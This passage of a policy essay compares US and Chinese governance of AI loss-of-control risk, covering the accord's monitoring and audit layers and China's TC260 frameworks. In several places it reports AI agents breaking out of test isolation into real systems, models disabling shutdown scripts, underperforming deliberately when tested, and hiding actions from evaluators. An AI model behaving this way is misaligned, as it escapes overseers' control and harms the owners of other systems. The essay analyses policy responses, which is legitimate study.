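A more dramatic version of the argument adds that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a "decisive strategic advantage". The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term in *Superintelligence* (2014) for an advantage large enough to allow complete world domination. On this view, recursive self-improvement would turn a lead of months into an enormous one. The leader could then use its AI to break into a rival's military networks, find its hidden weapons and stop it from ever catching up.

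Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Thompson that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has claimed that a China with superintelligent AI could demolish US cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep America permanently subservient. If that is right, building superintelligence a few months after China would be as bad for America as never building it, and a government might reasonably accept large risks to come first.

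Sheehan agrees that the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma, but doubts that crossing a threshold of superintelligence would settle the contest. He reports that nuclear-security specialists "have a very hard time getting behind that idea". The logic of deterrence suggests some reasons for their doubt. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker has to disable almost every weapon at once, including those on submarines at sea, because a few surviving weapons could still destroy cities. AI might greatly speed up the search for submarines or for flaws in command systems. But the attacker could not rehearse the full operation, and would have to risk the country's survival on a system it might not understand.

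Cyberweapons have also had modest results. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli program that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, needed the personal involvement of two US presidents and delayed Iran's nuclear work without ending it. Superintelligence would by definition be better at such things than the people who built Stuxnet, so the comparison does not refute Bessent. Still, neither a decisive advantage from AI nor human extinction by AI has been demonstrated, and officials who dismiss extinction as speculation should be wary of basing policy on a decisive advantage.

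The case for winning first also depends on the advantage lasting. An essay reproduced in Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies this as a central disagreement. Some people think rivals can imitate a breakthrough quickly, while others expect catching up to get slower and costlier. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers. If they are right, faster American progress also speeds up China's. David Sacks, then Trump's "AI czar", argued in August 2025 that the leading models were clustering in ability, with none pulling away. He was rebutting predictions of doom, but his argument counts equally against a decisive advantage.

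More seriously, Bessent's claim conflicts with Trump's. An AI system able to disarm a nuclear state would be catastrophic if it acted on its own, so a person cannot consistently cite that power as the reason to hurry and also laugh at the idea of losing control of it. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, avoids this inconsistency. At a hearing published as the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), he predicted that AI would soon speed up its own development and concluded that the government should monitor the most advanced systems in real time, as "a national security imperative".

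When American officials talk about winning the AI race, they mostly mean a contest for customers and standards. Senator Ted Budd, who chaired the Senate hearing, wanted the world to adopt AI within an American-led "technology ecosystem", much as it adopted the American internet. This goal assumes nothing about superintelligence, and a delay of a few months would not ruin it. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy* goes further and criticises the United States for chasing superintelligence "in pursuit of permanent dominance" while China builds AI for industry.

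Trump may not hold the strategic version of this view at all. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, said in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) that Trump sees China through an economic lens and that the wider technology competition does not register with him. Sullivan is a political opponent, but his account fits Trump's decision in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. A president who expected the first superintelligence to decide everything would be unlikely to let a rival buy chips that could help build it.

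### From Biden's order to the Action Plan

Federal policy began with an emphasis on safety. In October 2023 Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023), which listed safety and security first among its eight principles. It defined "dual-use foundation models" as broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Two of its three examples of such threats were forms of misuse, involving weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. The third was "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception.

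Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make companies tell the government when they were training models that met this definition, how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. Until officials settled on a better threshold, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a figure later used in California's laws and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. So in 2023 the United States had a rule that covered loss of control, but it only required companies to report.

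Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Three days later he signed a replacement that made it national policy to "sustain and enhance" America's "global AI dominance", as quoted in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. Advisers had 180 days to write a plan. MeriTalk's *White House Aims for AI Action Plan Within 6 Months* adds that the new order directed agencies to identify and undo measures they had taken under Biden's, and called for AI free of "ideological bias". Budd later described the Biden order as a European style of regulation that many feared would suffocate start-ups. These complaints are about the order as a whole, and its clause on human control seems to have been dropped because the entire order was revoked.

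Vice-President JD Vance explained the new approach to foreign governments at a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he told them. He also urged governments to check, when large companies ask for safety rules, whether the rules would mainly protect those companies from competitors. The United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. That June the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which continued to test models.

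America's AI Action Plan followed in July under the title *Winning the Race*. It aimed to remove regulation, speed up the building of data centres and export American AI. It also said that engineers often cannot explain why a model produces a particular output, and recommended research into interpretability and control on the grounds that armed forces cannot rely on systems whose behaviour they cannot predict. The new administration therefore still addressed part of the technical problem behind loss of control, but treated it as a matter of military reliability.

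### The campaign against state laws

If American rules help China, separate rules in fifty states may help it even more. In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws to Trump's budget bill. Cruz rewrote the ban for the Senate as a condition on federal broadband money. Republican governors, state attorneys general and child-safety groups objected, and on 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The margin is poor evidence that senators feared loss of control, because opponents talked mainly about protecting children, musicians' voices and states' rights.

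Kinsey Fabrizio, who heads the Consumer Technology Association, repeated the industry's request at the House hearing that September. She said that legislators had introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025 and that the patchwork was "crippling" for a start-up. Her complaint is fair for many state bills, but it applies much less to the California and New York laws on catastrophic risk, which place their most extensive duties only on very large companies.

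After Congress declined a second time to block the state laws, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told the commerce secretary to list the most burdensome ones. States on the list risked losing some broadband funds. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal standard that would override state laws but leave those on child safety alone, presumably with the 99–1 vote in mind. The order could not itself cancel a state law, because that takes Congress or a court. Illinois passed its audit requirement seven months later.

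### The turn of 2026

The US government scrutinized the most advanced models more closely during 2026, even as officials continued to reject regulation. In February, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued at a summit in Delhi for "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). By May, Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine models before release. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) lists cybersecurity and misuse among the risks under review.

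An order of 2 June extended the idea and let companies decline. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order mainly as a way to defend government networks. Officials kept the review framework confidential, and the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked Trump to publish it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

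That same month the administration banned two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for about two weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar (2026) points out in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that officials had to rely on export-control law because no AI safety law gave them the power. The ban shows that the administration was willing to impose restraints when it saw a threat, but the threat in this case was misuse by people, which fits easily into national security.

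Amodei's essay of 12 September called for the industry to slow down, and Trump responded scathingly. He blamed "negative forces" for warning of "things that won't happen", and called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy". "The robots are not going to be taking over the world," he told an audience by telephone on 14 September. Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading company wanted rules that would hobble newer rivals, and told the laboratories to slow down by themselves if their models frightened them. That suggestion does not answer Amodei's point about competition.

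Even then, Trump conceded that "we can put guardrails", and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, wanted "some safety measures" so that AI "doesn't run away". Johnson proposed a meeting of the industry's leaders.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Trump met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, on 29 September, and they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure the models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent outsider should check again. A committee of independent directors should receive the reports and make sure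 the company fixes any problems reported.

The signatories accepted that it might "eventually" make sense to turn these measures into law. For now the accord creates no legal requirement. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

It also had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the government's Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) describes what they agreed. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, replaced it on the list.

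| Layer in the accord | Commitment of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing an audit |
| Board committee | "Aim" to hold a meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027 |

On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and asked Congress to put the new term into law. The order makes the debate harder to follow, because the term may now refer to a passport-information chatbot in a federal document, while the sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act use it to mean a future system that they believe nobody should build.

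### A change of view or of wording?

The accord asks companies to monitor alignment and to stop models from breaking into other systems, which is new for this administration. Trump signed it two weeks after dismissing the danger. Breaking into other systems is a fair description of what OpenAI's agents had done that summer. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes similar language from the White House's December statement, so the concern lasted beyond the signing ceremony.

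But Trump gave up very little by signing the accord. In September he had objected to slowing down and to outside control of the industry, and the accord provides for neither. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks treated it as the companies' acceptance of responsibility. Trump also had an electoral reason to be seen acting, because midterm elections were five weeks away and voters were souring on AI.

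The accord calls for outside audits and board oversight, which Biden never required, but it is voluntary. Companies had to give the government their safety-test results under Biden's order, whereas the accord's auditors report to the company's own board.

The administration's view of restraint has most likely not changed, but it now recognizes one more danger. It was already willing to act on cyberattacks, and in the summer of 2026 a misaligned AI system carried one out. Federal policy could then treat loss of control as a kind of hacking, without anyone in the White House having to agree with Amodei about where it might lead. A firmer test comes on 31 December, the deadline for each company to have an auditor, when officials must decide what to do about any that have missed it.

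## China's official view that AI must spread and stay under human control

Like the Trump administration, Chinese officials want AI to develop quickly, but they speak much more readily about the risk of losing control of it. A national standards committee has listed loss of control as a risk since 2024, and in July 2026 President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". Neither Xi nor the committee concludes that China should slow down. Officials hold that AI should spread throughout the economy, that good security makes this possible, and that the state is strong enough to control the technology.

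### Development first

The standards committee, TC260, writes the fullest official catalogue of AI risks. In *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (TC260, 2026), it calls innovation the "first priority" and risk prevention the "starting point and end goal" of its work. Officials reconcile the two by arguing that security helps AI spread, since a bank or hospital that distrusts AI will not adopt it. In June 2026 the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, used the idea as a headline, *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* (2026), which means roughly "escorting high-quality AI development with high-level security". Xinhua, the state news agency, reports in *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026) that Xi compares AI to a legendary horse that can cover a thousand li in a day, and wants it to run "both fast and steadily".

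Chinese officials also see falling behind in AI as a danger. In *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*, Yu Xiaohui (2026) relays Xi's view that faster AI development is a strategic question for China. Yu heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank that ranks loss of control fairly low among AI risks.

This position rests largely on confidence in the state. An American computer scientist might worry about an AI system that nobody can stop, but Lily Kuo suggests in The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) that officials in Beijing could simply cut the power, shut down the internet and arrest whoever was responsible. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the prevailing view among Chinese policymakers is that AI is powerful but governable.

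The idea of pulling the plug has some merit. Chinese regulators already decide which chatbots may open to the public, and few Chinese companies could resist an order to switch one off. Ted Lieu is still trying to get a comparable power through the US Congress. But a shutdown order has the same gap as Lieu's kill switch, because Chinese companies publish many open-weight models and, as TC260 concedes, nobody can repair every copy. An order also works only if somebody notices the trouble in time, and TC260 reports that some models have concealed their actions from evaluators.

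### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so official translators choose between them. The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) publishes an AI Safety Governance Framework, and both names contain *anquan* in Chinese, as does the Ministry of State Security's. A robot that injures a worker, a hacked power station and a forged video of a Party leader are all *anquan* problems. TC260 also lists foreign export controls among the "inherent" *anquan* risks of AI, because they can cut off the supply of chips and software.

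Because the word is so broad, readers can easily overestimate how much Chinese regulation concerns loss of control. China's first binding rules on AI were mainly about content. Rules from 2022 covered the algorithms that recommend news and videos, and required companies to register those that could sway public opinion. Rules on synthetic media, in force from January 2023, required labels on deepfakes. That August, rules on generative AI required providers to uphold "core socialist values". They apply to services offered to the public, so they don't cover a model while the company that built it uses it only internally, which is the stage that most worries Dario Amodei.

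Before a company opens a chatbot to the public, it must file the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and propaganda, examined a 2025 standard that sets out the tests for these models. It covers 31 risks, with violations of core socialist values at the top. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least monthly. One set of sample questions treats Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity and academic research as a possible form of terrorism or extremism. When the group asked models from Zhipu and DeepSeek to recommend exchange programmes on Uyghur culture, both replied only that the government was working hard to preserve ethnic traditions.

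A model could pass such tests and still resist being switched off, because the tests mostly check its answers rather than its actions. But the filing system does give Beijing a compulsory checkpoint before release, which Washington lacks. The CAC could add tests for evasion or deception without building a new institution.

Chinese officials began to use "AI safety" more broadly in 2024. In July, the Party's Central Committee called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system" in a passage on public safety. An analyst interviewed by China Media Project considered this the first direct reference in such a senior document to AI safety in this broader sense, rather than as control of content. The analyst also thought that leaders had come to see AI governance as a matter of national power, and no longer mainly as one of managing public opinion, which they could leave to the CAC. TC260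 published its first framework in September.

### Three frameworks in three years

The CAC guides the work, and TC260 brings together technical institutes, universities and companies to do it. Alibaba and Huawei are among the contributors to version 2.0, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). The frameworks are guidance rather than law, so their writers can describe remote dangers without imposing a burden on anyone. Each version has described loss of control in more detail.

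| | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger | Future AI might gather resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control | A sudden "leap" in intelligence might come first | AI already shows a "self-accelerating trend", and some models have evaded shutdown and broken out of tests |
| Where it appears | Last item in the list of risks, under ethics | A governance principle of its own, and first among the principles for trustworthy AI | The same principle, now naming AI agents; also among flaws in models and threats to networks |
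| Response | Emergency controls for AI in key sectors | People keep the final decision; circuit breakers and "one-click control" | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response; an appendix on managing the risks of agents |

*AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (TC260, 2024) raised the possibility of AI "attempting to seize control from humans" but proposed no technical measure specifically for that case. The closest measure was emergency controls on AI in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive areas. Version 2.0, released a year later, added the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to an expert commentary on the regulator's website, which The Straits Times cited in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the principle was meant to guard against dangers to human survival. Hong Yanqing, a professor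 at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in another official explainer that version 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy.

The committee released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual Cybersecurity Week. In the preface, it treats recursive self-improvement as already under way, saying that AI shows a "self-accelerating trend" (自加速态势) because models have begun to optimise and improve themselves. It calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether the speed and direction of this process will outrun human foresight and control. It also wants work on shared international principles for catastrophic AI risks. Version 1.0 promised timely measures against threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights, and version 3.0 adds threats to human survival.

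TC260 also cites new evidence. In a box on "unexpected autonomous behaviour", it reports that some models have altered or disabled shutdown scripts to finish a task, and that others deliberately performed worse when they detected a test. It adds that models trying to raise their test scores broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems. It names no company, but the description fits what OpenAI's agents did that summer. TC260 now classes this behaviour as a flaw in models, alongside invented facts and weak safeguards, whereas in 2024 it treated loss of control as an ethical question for the future.

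The section on agents identifies four risks. An agent may have more permissions than it needs, misunderstand its instructions while planning, use a tool that somebody has tampered with, or store false information in its memory and act on it later. All four are ordinary engineering problems that people can work on without any view about superintelligence. A separate passage on cybersecurity goes further, describing an agent with a legitimate task that forms the intention to attack another system and carries out the attack by itself, in severe cases causing a widespread incident without warning. The longest of the three appendices is an "Agentic AI risk management framework", which suggests that the committee expects most of the practical work to be on agents.

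Wen Yuheng, a specialist in AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, confirms in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 3.0 is not mandatory, but expects regulators to use it as a benchmark. As a precedent, TC260 turned the first framework into a draft list of technical standards within four months, and some of the standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force by October 2025. Ten days after publishing the second framework, it invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding requirements much faster than the United States does. So far, however, the clearest example is content labelling, which the government already wanted.

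### Guidelines for agents and the missing AI law

China's rules for AI agents come closest to addressing loss of control. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines that, as The Straits Times reports, require developers to get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and software flaws. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

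An agent that deletes the wrong files would presumably count as an operational loss of control, so the phrase covers far more than catastrophe. Companies that can interrupt an agent in small emergencies would still have some of what they need to handle a large one. It is less clear how users could keep the final say if they hand over long tasks to avoid approving each step.

China has no general AI law. The State Council, the country's cabinet, announced plans for one in 2023, but later legislative programmes were vaguer about it. By late 2025 the consultancy Concordia AI judged, in its newsletter AI Safety in China, that a comprehensive law was still under consideration but not urgent. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader legislation, which is still some way from a bill.

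In the meantime, the government has added AI to existing law. *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展* (Zou, 2026) describes a new article in the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026. One sentence of the new article commits the state both to supporting AI research, data and computing power and to improving ethical norms, risk monitoring and supervision. The revised law also raises the maximum fine to 10 million yuan, roughly $1.4 million, for operators whose neglect of their cybersecurity duties has especially serious consequences. An AI agent that breaks into other companies' networks might lead to such a fine, but the law would treat the incident as a cybersecurity failure.

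On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI disputes. Under it, courts should generally hold a party liable only if it was at fault, and should weigh how autonomous and transparent the system was. Zou, whose main examples are face-swapping and cloned voices, expects judges to work out what "degree of autonomy" means case by case. That approach suits harms that happen often and leave a claimant able to sue, but an irreversible loss of control would meet neither condition.

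### Xi, the security minister and *Qiushi*

Xi's speech at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 carries more political weight than anything TC260 publishes. He called for AI to be a "trusted tool" for humanity. One of his four broad recommendations was to strengthen awareness of risk and keep AI safe and controllable. He wanted officials to judge precisely how much to regulate and to improve measures against loss of control (失控) in good time. The speech came four days before OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-ins, so it was not a response to them.

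Chinese officials usually repeat a leader's wording, and they took up Xi's quickly. Xi had asked for a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. In version 3.0, TC260 repeats that list almost word for word under the principle on preventing loss of control, and adds Xi's phrase about human control. The repetition makes it hard to tell how many officials share the worry, since citing Xi is safe whether or not they do. On 1 December, People's Daily's *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026) still opened with the same instruction to keep AI safe and controllable.

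Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, gave a different account of the danger on 13 September, in an essay for a magazine affiliated with the CAC. By Chen's figures, more than 500 million people in China were using AI products by June 2026. The financial website 金融界, in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), gives Chen's six categories of risk:

1. Political security: hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict.
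2. Cyberattacks: models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber make it much easier to find software flaws and exploit them.
3. Espionage and leaks: foreign agencies gather secrets with AI, and Chinese users give sensitive data to foreign products.
4. Monopoly: countries that lead in AI restrict other countries' access to technology.
5. Social governance: opaque algorithms and automated decisions outpace the law and leave it unclear who is responsible.
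6. War: whichever side has the better algorithms for finding and striking targets gains the initiative.

Chen's six categories of threat do not include loss of control. Chen mentions advanced American models as weapons that a state or organisation could use, although by then OpenAI's agents had attacked other companies without anyone directing the steps. The omission may partly reflect Chen's job, since intelligence services look for enemies and five of the six categories involve, or could easily involve, a human adversary. Still, the list is long enough that a minister who ranked rogue AI among the main threats to China could have included it. Chen recommends stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, and more domestic technology. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, notes that the essay appeared as Beijing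 was dismissing American proposals for a slowdown.

The most alarming language appeared in a November 2026 article in *Qiushi*, the Party's leading theoretical journal, about an "intelligence explosion" that could threaten human survival. More than 20 researchers, most of them prominent in the West, had raised the same idea in September. An article in *Qiushi* does not create policy, but officials throughout the Party read the journal as a guide to what they may discuss, so the subject is no longer confined to the Chinese scientists who have warned about it for years.

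### Why CAICT ranked the risk fairly low

In a 58-page report in November 2025, CAICT rated AI risks by how much harm they could do, how likely they were and how mature the technology behind them was. It gave leaks from chatbots in certain industries a medium priority because they were likely but not very serious. It gave loss of control of AGI a "medium-low priority". According to AI Safety in China, CAICT considered the potential harm very high but thought it unlikely to happen soon and the technology immature. CAICT recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

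The method is biased towards delay, because serious work on a risk will start late if the risk moves up the list only as the technology matures. American advocates of early legislation fear this kind of delay. Very severe harm can also justify a high priority even when it is unlikely, which is why countries pay for pandemic defences in years without a pandemic. Still, CAICT's estimate of likelihood was reasonable at the time, and Yoshua Bengio and colleagues reached a similar judgement from evidence of the same period.

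The estimate is now a year old. In version 3.0, TC260 says models have shown several of the relevant behaviours, so CAICT would probably have to raise its likelihood figure if it repeated the exercise. It might still leave the overall priority unchanged.

CAICT belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which wants AI adopted quickly, but the low ranking also had some support outside the ministry. The report's four authors also had ties to the Ministry of Public Security and an industry alliance, according to ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. Ding also notes that CAICT's safety benchmark tested models for an "appeal for power" and an "inclination for anti-humanity" in April 2024, but that an update in May 2025 reported only on hallucination, the tendency to present invented facts as true.

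### Real concern or cheap words?

Foreign analysts disagree about how seriously to take China's official concern with AI safety. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) argued that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing, though it remained tied to competition with other countries. China Media Project thinks that Western researchers have mistaken a shared vocabulary for shared concerns. It points to a safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024, which some Western analysts welcomed as a sign of consensus. Ten of the signatories also contributed to the standard that puts core socialist values first. This suggests that the companies meant more by safety than a Western reader would, including censorship of chatbots, but they could still be worried about losing control of their AI systems.

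The framework's intended audience is one reason to think the concern is real. A government that only wanted to impress foreigners would have little reason to fill a technical document with advice on agents' permissions and memory. Sheehan and Singer note that officials launched version 2.0 at Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, and took a different initiative to the United Nations the following week. They conclude that the framework was mainly a guide for Chinese regulators and standards bodies. They also see a motive unrelated to foreign opinion, since an AI system that escapes human control also escapes the Party's control. The Party tries to keep every powerful organisation in the country under its authority, so it has a strong reason to care about this whatever it thinks about the future of humanity.

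This language also has diplomatic uses. TC260 publishes its frameworks in English as well as Chinese, and in version 3.0 it promotes the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China sponsors. In Shanghai, Xi combined the call for human control with criticism of countries that put their own security above everyone else's, an obvious reference to American export controls. Lim (2026) argues in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that Beijing wants an equal place in setting standards. Talking about catastrophic risk helps a government claim such a place, and the government gives up almost nothing by doing so while the text is not binding.

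Channing Lee looks instead at which parts of the state have power. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), an essay for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, Lee argues that Americans debate safety versus speed, while Chinese officials mainly debate control versus speed. The Ministry of State Security and the CAC favor control, by which Lee means the Party's command of information, data and social order. The industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's main economic planner, favor speed. Both are central to a plan that aims to have AI agents and similar products in use almost everywhere by 2030.

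People who work on frontier risks have much weaker institutions behind them. Lee names the science ministry, which helped write trial rules on research ethics, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has defined "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangerous capabilities. Companies do some safety work, but they have more to fear from a politically offensive answer from their models, which can immediately threaten their business. Lee also finds little sign in published military doctrine that the armed forces want restraint, and questions whose control Xi means when he calls for human control.

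The division is not strict, as Lee acknowledges. The industry ministry helped to issue the rules on labelling, and the CAC supervises the committee that writes the frameworks. The CAC's role matters more for loss of control, because it gives the concern the backing of one of China's most powerful regulators. The CAC has overseen three increasingly specific warnings about loss of control, though it spends most of its effort on content. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) similarly describes Beijing's more immediate fear as people using AI to tear society apart.

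Signalling alone does not explain the technical detail or the guidelines for agents very well. But if loss of control were a leading priority, it would probably appear in Chen's list and in the tests that a model must pass before release. The evidence fits a concern that is real but secondary, stronger among specialists than in the most powerful ministries, and useful to the leadership abroad.

A measure that put a Chinese developer at a disadvantage would be much better evidence than another framework. For example, the CAC could refuse to register a model that deceived its evaluators. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed a stronger measure: a law that would let the State Council suspend the development or use of AI systems that threaten human survival. Zhou would set strict conditions on that power to prevent abuse, and admits that Chinese lawyers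 do not yet agree that the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

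## Chinese scientists who warn of losing control

Some of China's best-known computer scientists warned about loss of control years before TC260 did. Several of them advise people close to the top of the state, though they can't organise voters or lobby an opposition party because the Communist Party doesn't allow independent political campaigns.

### Gao Wen's paper of 2021

In June 2021 Gao Wen of Peking University and six colleagues published *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. They argued that an AGI system might keep improving itself until it far surpassed human abilities. According to Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, they expected this to be "inevitably" catastrophic unless people had prepared adequate countermeasures.

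Gao and his colleagues traced the danger to three causes: nobody can explain how the models work, algorithms and hardware are unreliable, and a system with its own consciousness might not obey. They proposed judging a system by its capabilities, motives and behaviour. They also recommended that researchers make models interpretable and strictly limit the models' basic values, and that whoever deploys a system choose its motives carefully.

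The paper is weaker on solutions. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that the paper recommends evolutionary algorithms as a way to give AGI human values, then calls this extremely difficult and falls back on simulating an entire human brain. Its basic argument was not new either, since it cites Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The paper mattered mainly because Gao sits on several of the government's scientific advisory bodies. The academy had also funded the work, under a project meant to promote both AI *anquan* and China's freedom from foreign technology.

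In 2018 Gao became the first scientist to brief the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, on AI. That was almost three years before the paper, though people sometimes cite the briefing as a sign that the leadership has heard the case about AGI. Gao has not become more alarmed since the paper, and in 2024 he described AGI as a distant possibility.

### The advisers and what they argue

Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University has been blunter. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new species much more powerful than humans and said, "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and graduates of his undergraduate programme have founded several of the country's leading AI companies. A few weeks before the conference, Xi Jinping had sent him a public letter praising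 his scientific work.

Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, is a policy scholar who advises the State Council. He chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance when it published ethical norms in September 2021, one of which was to keep AI under human control at all times. In 2023 Xue and Yao wrote a paper with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others in which they warned of human extinction and asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

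Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu who is now at Tsinghua, signed the 2023 extinction statement. He expects AI to move from handling information to controlling machines and then to working with living things, and thinks the risk will grow at each stage. He wants every robot and AI agent registered to a person or company that is responsible for it. His clearest advisory role is international, as a senior adviser to Bengio's series of reports.

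Zeng Yi, who signed both 2023 statements, sits on a national committee that helps shape AI governance. He also directs a Beijing institute that tests Chinese models, and he has briefed the UN Security Council. In January 2026, People's Daily published a conversation with him about superintelligence. That July, he told a forum in Beijing that there had always been a risk of AI replacing humanity and causing its extinction, according to the news site Guancha.

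Zhou Bowen runs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. He proposes an "AI-45° Law", which holds that safety should keep pace with capability, following the diagonal on a graph of the two. In his view, capability is now far ahead. The law is hard to apply because nobody has a common unit for measuring both.

These scientists disagree about remedies. Huang Tiejun, a co-author of the 2021 paper who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. He later argued for building stronger defences instead of limiting AI's capabilities. Zhang Bo, who helped found the field in China, doubts that anyone can fully control an intelligent machine, because he thinks intelligence requires some freedom. He is also chief scientist at a company that sells AI safeguards, so he has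 a commercial reason to stress the danger.

Logogram suspects that some Chinese experts talk about AI safety partly to look like farsighted members of a global elite, especially those who took up the subject recently and have little to add. But many of the Chinese experts' speeches on AI safety were given in Chinese, at events in China with no foreign audience, so they were probably not meant to deceive foreigners.

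### How advice reaches the leadership

Technology executives dominate the AI debate in the US. In China, Sheehan explains, business leaders have less ability or desire to shape public debate, and academics fill the government's advisory committees. Until the leadership settles on a view of a subject, experts also have considerable freedom to discuss it in public.

The most prestigious channel is the Politburo's "collective study session", where a specialist lectures the leadership. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, known for research on systems that combine human and machine intelligence, lectured at the second session on AI, in April 2025. The official account included a warning of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and a call for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Such accounts give the leader's remarks but leave out the lecture, so outsiders cannot tell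 whether Zheng discussed loss of control.

Legal scholars have written complete AI laws. Zhou Hui's team published its first draft in 2023, with a licensing system for AI on a "negative list" of riskier products. Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law led a rival draft in 2024. Neither has official status, but if the leadership decides it wants a law, ministries will have text to borrow, much as American officials did in John Kingdon's account. Scientists can influence official wording more directly by helping standards committees such as TC260 write their frameworks.

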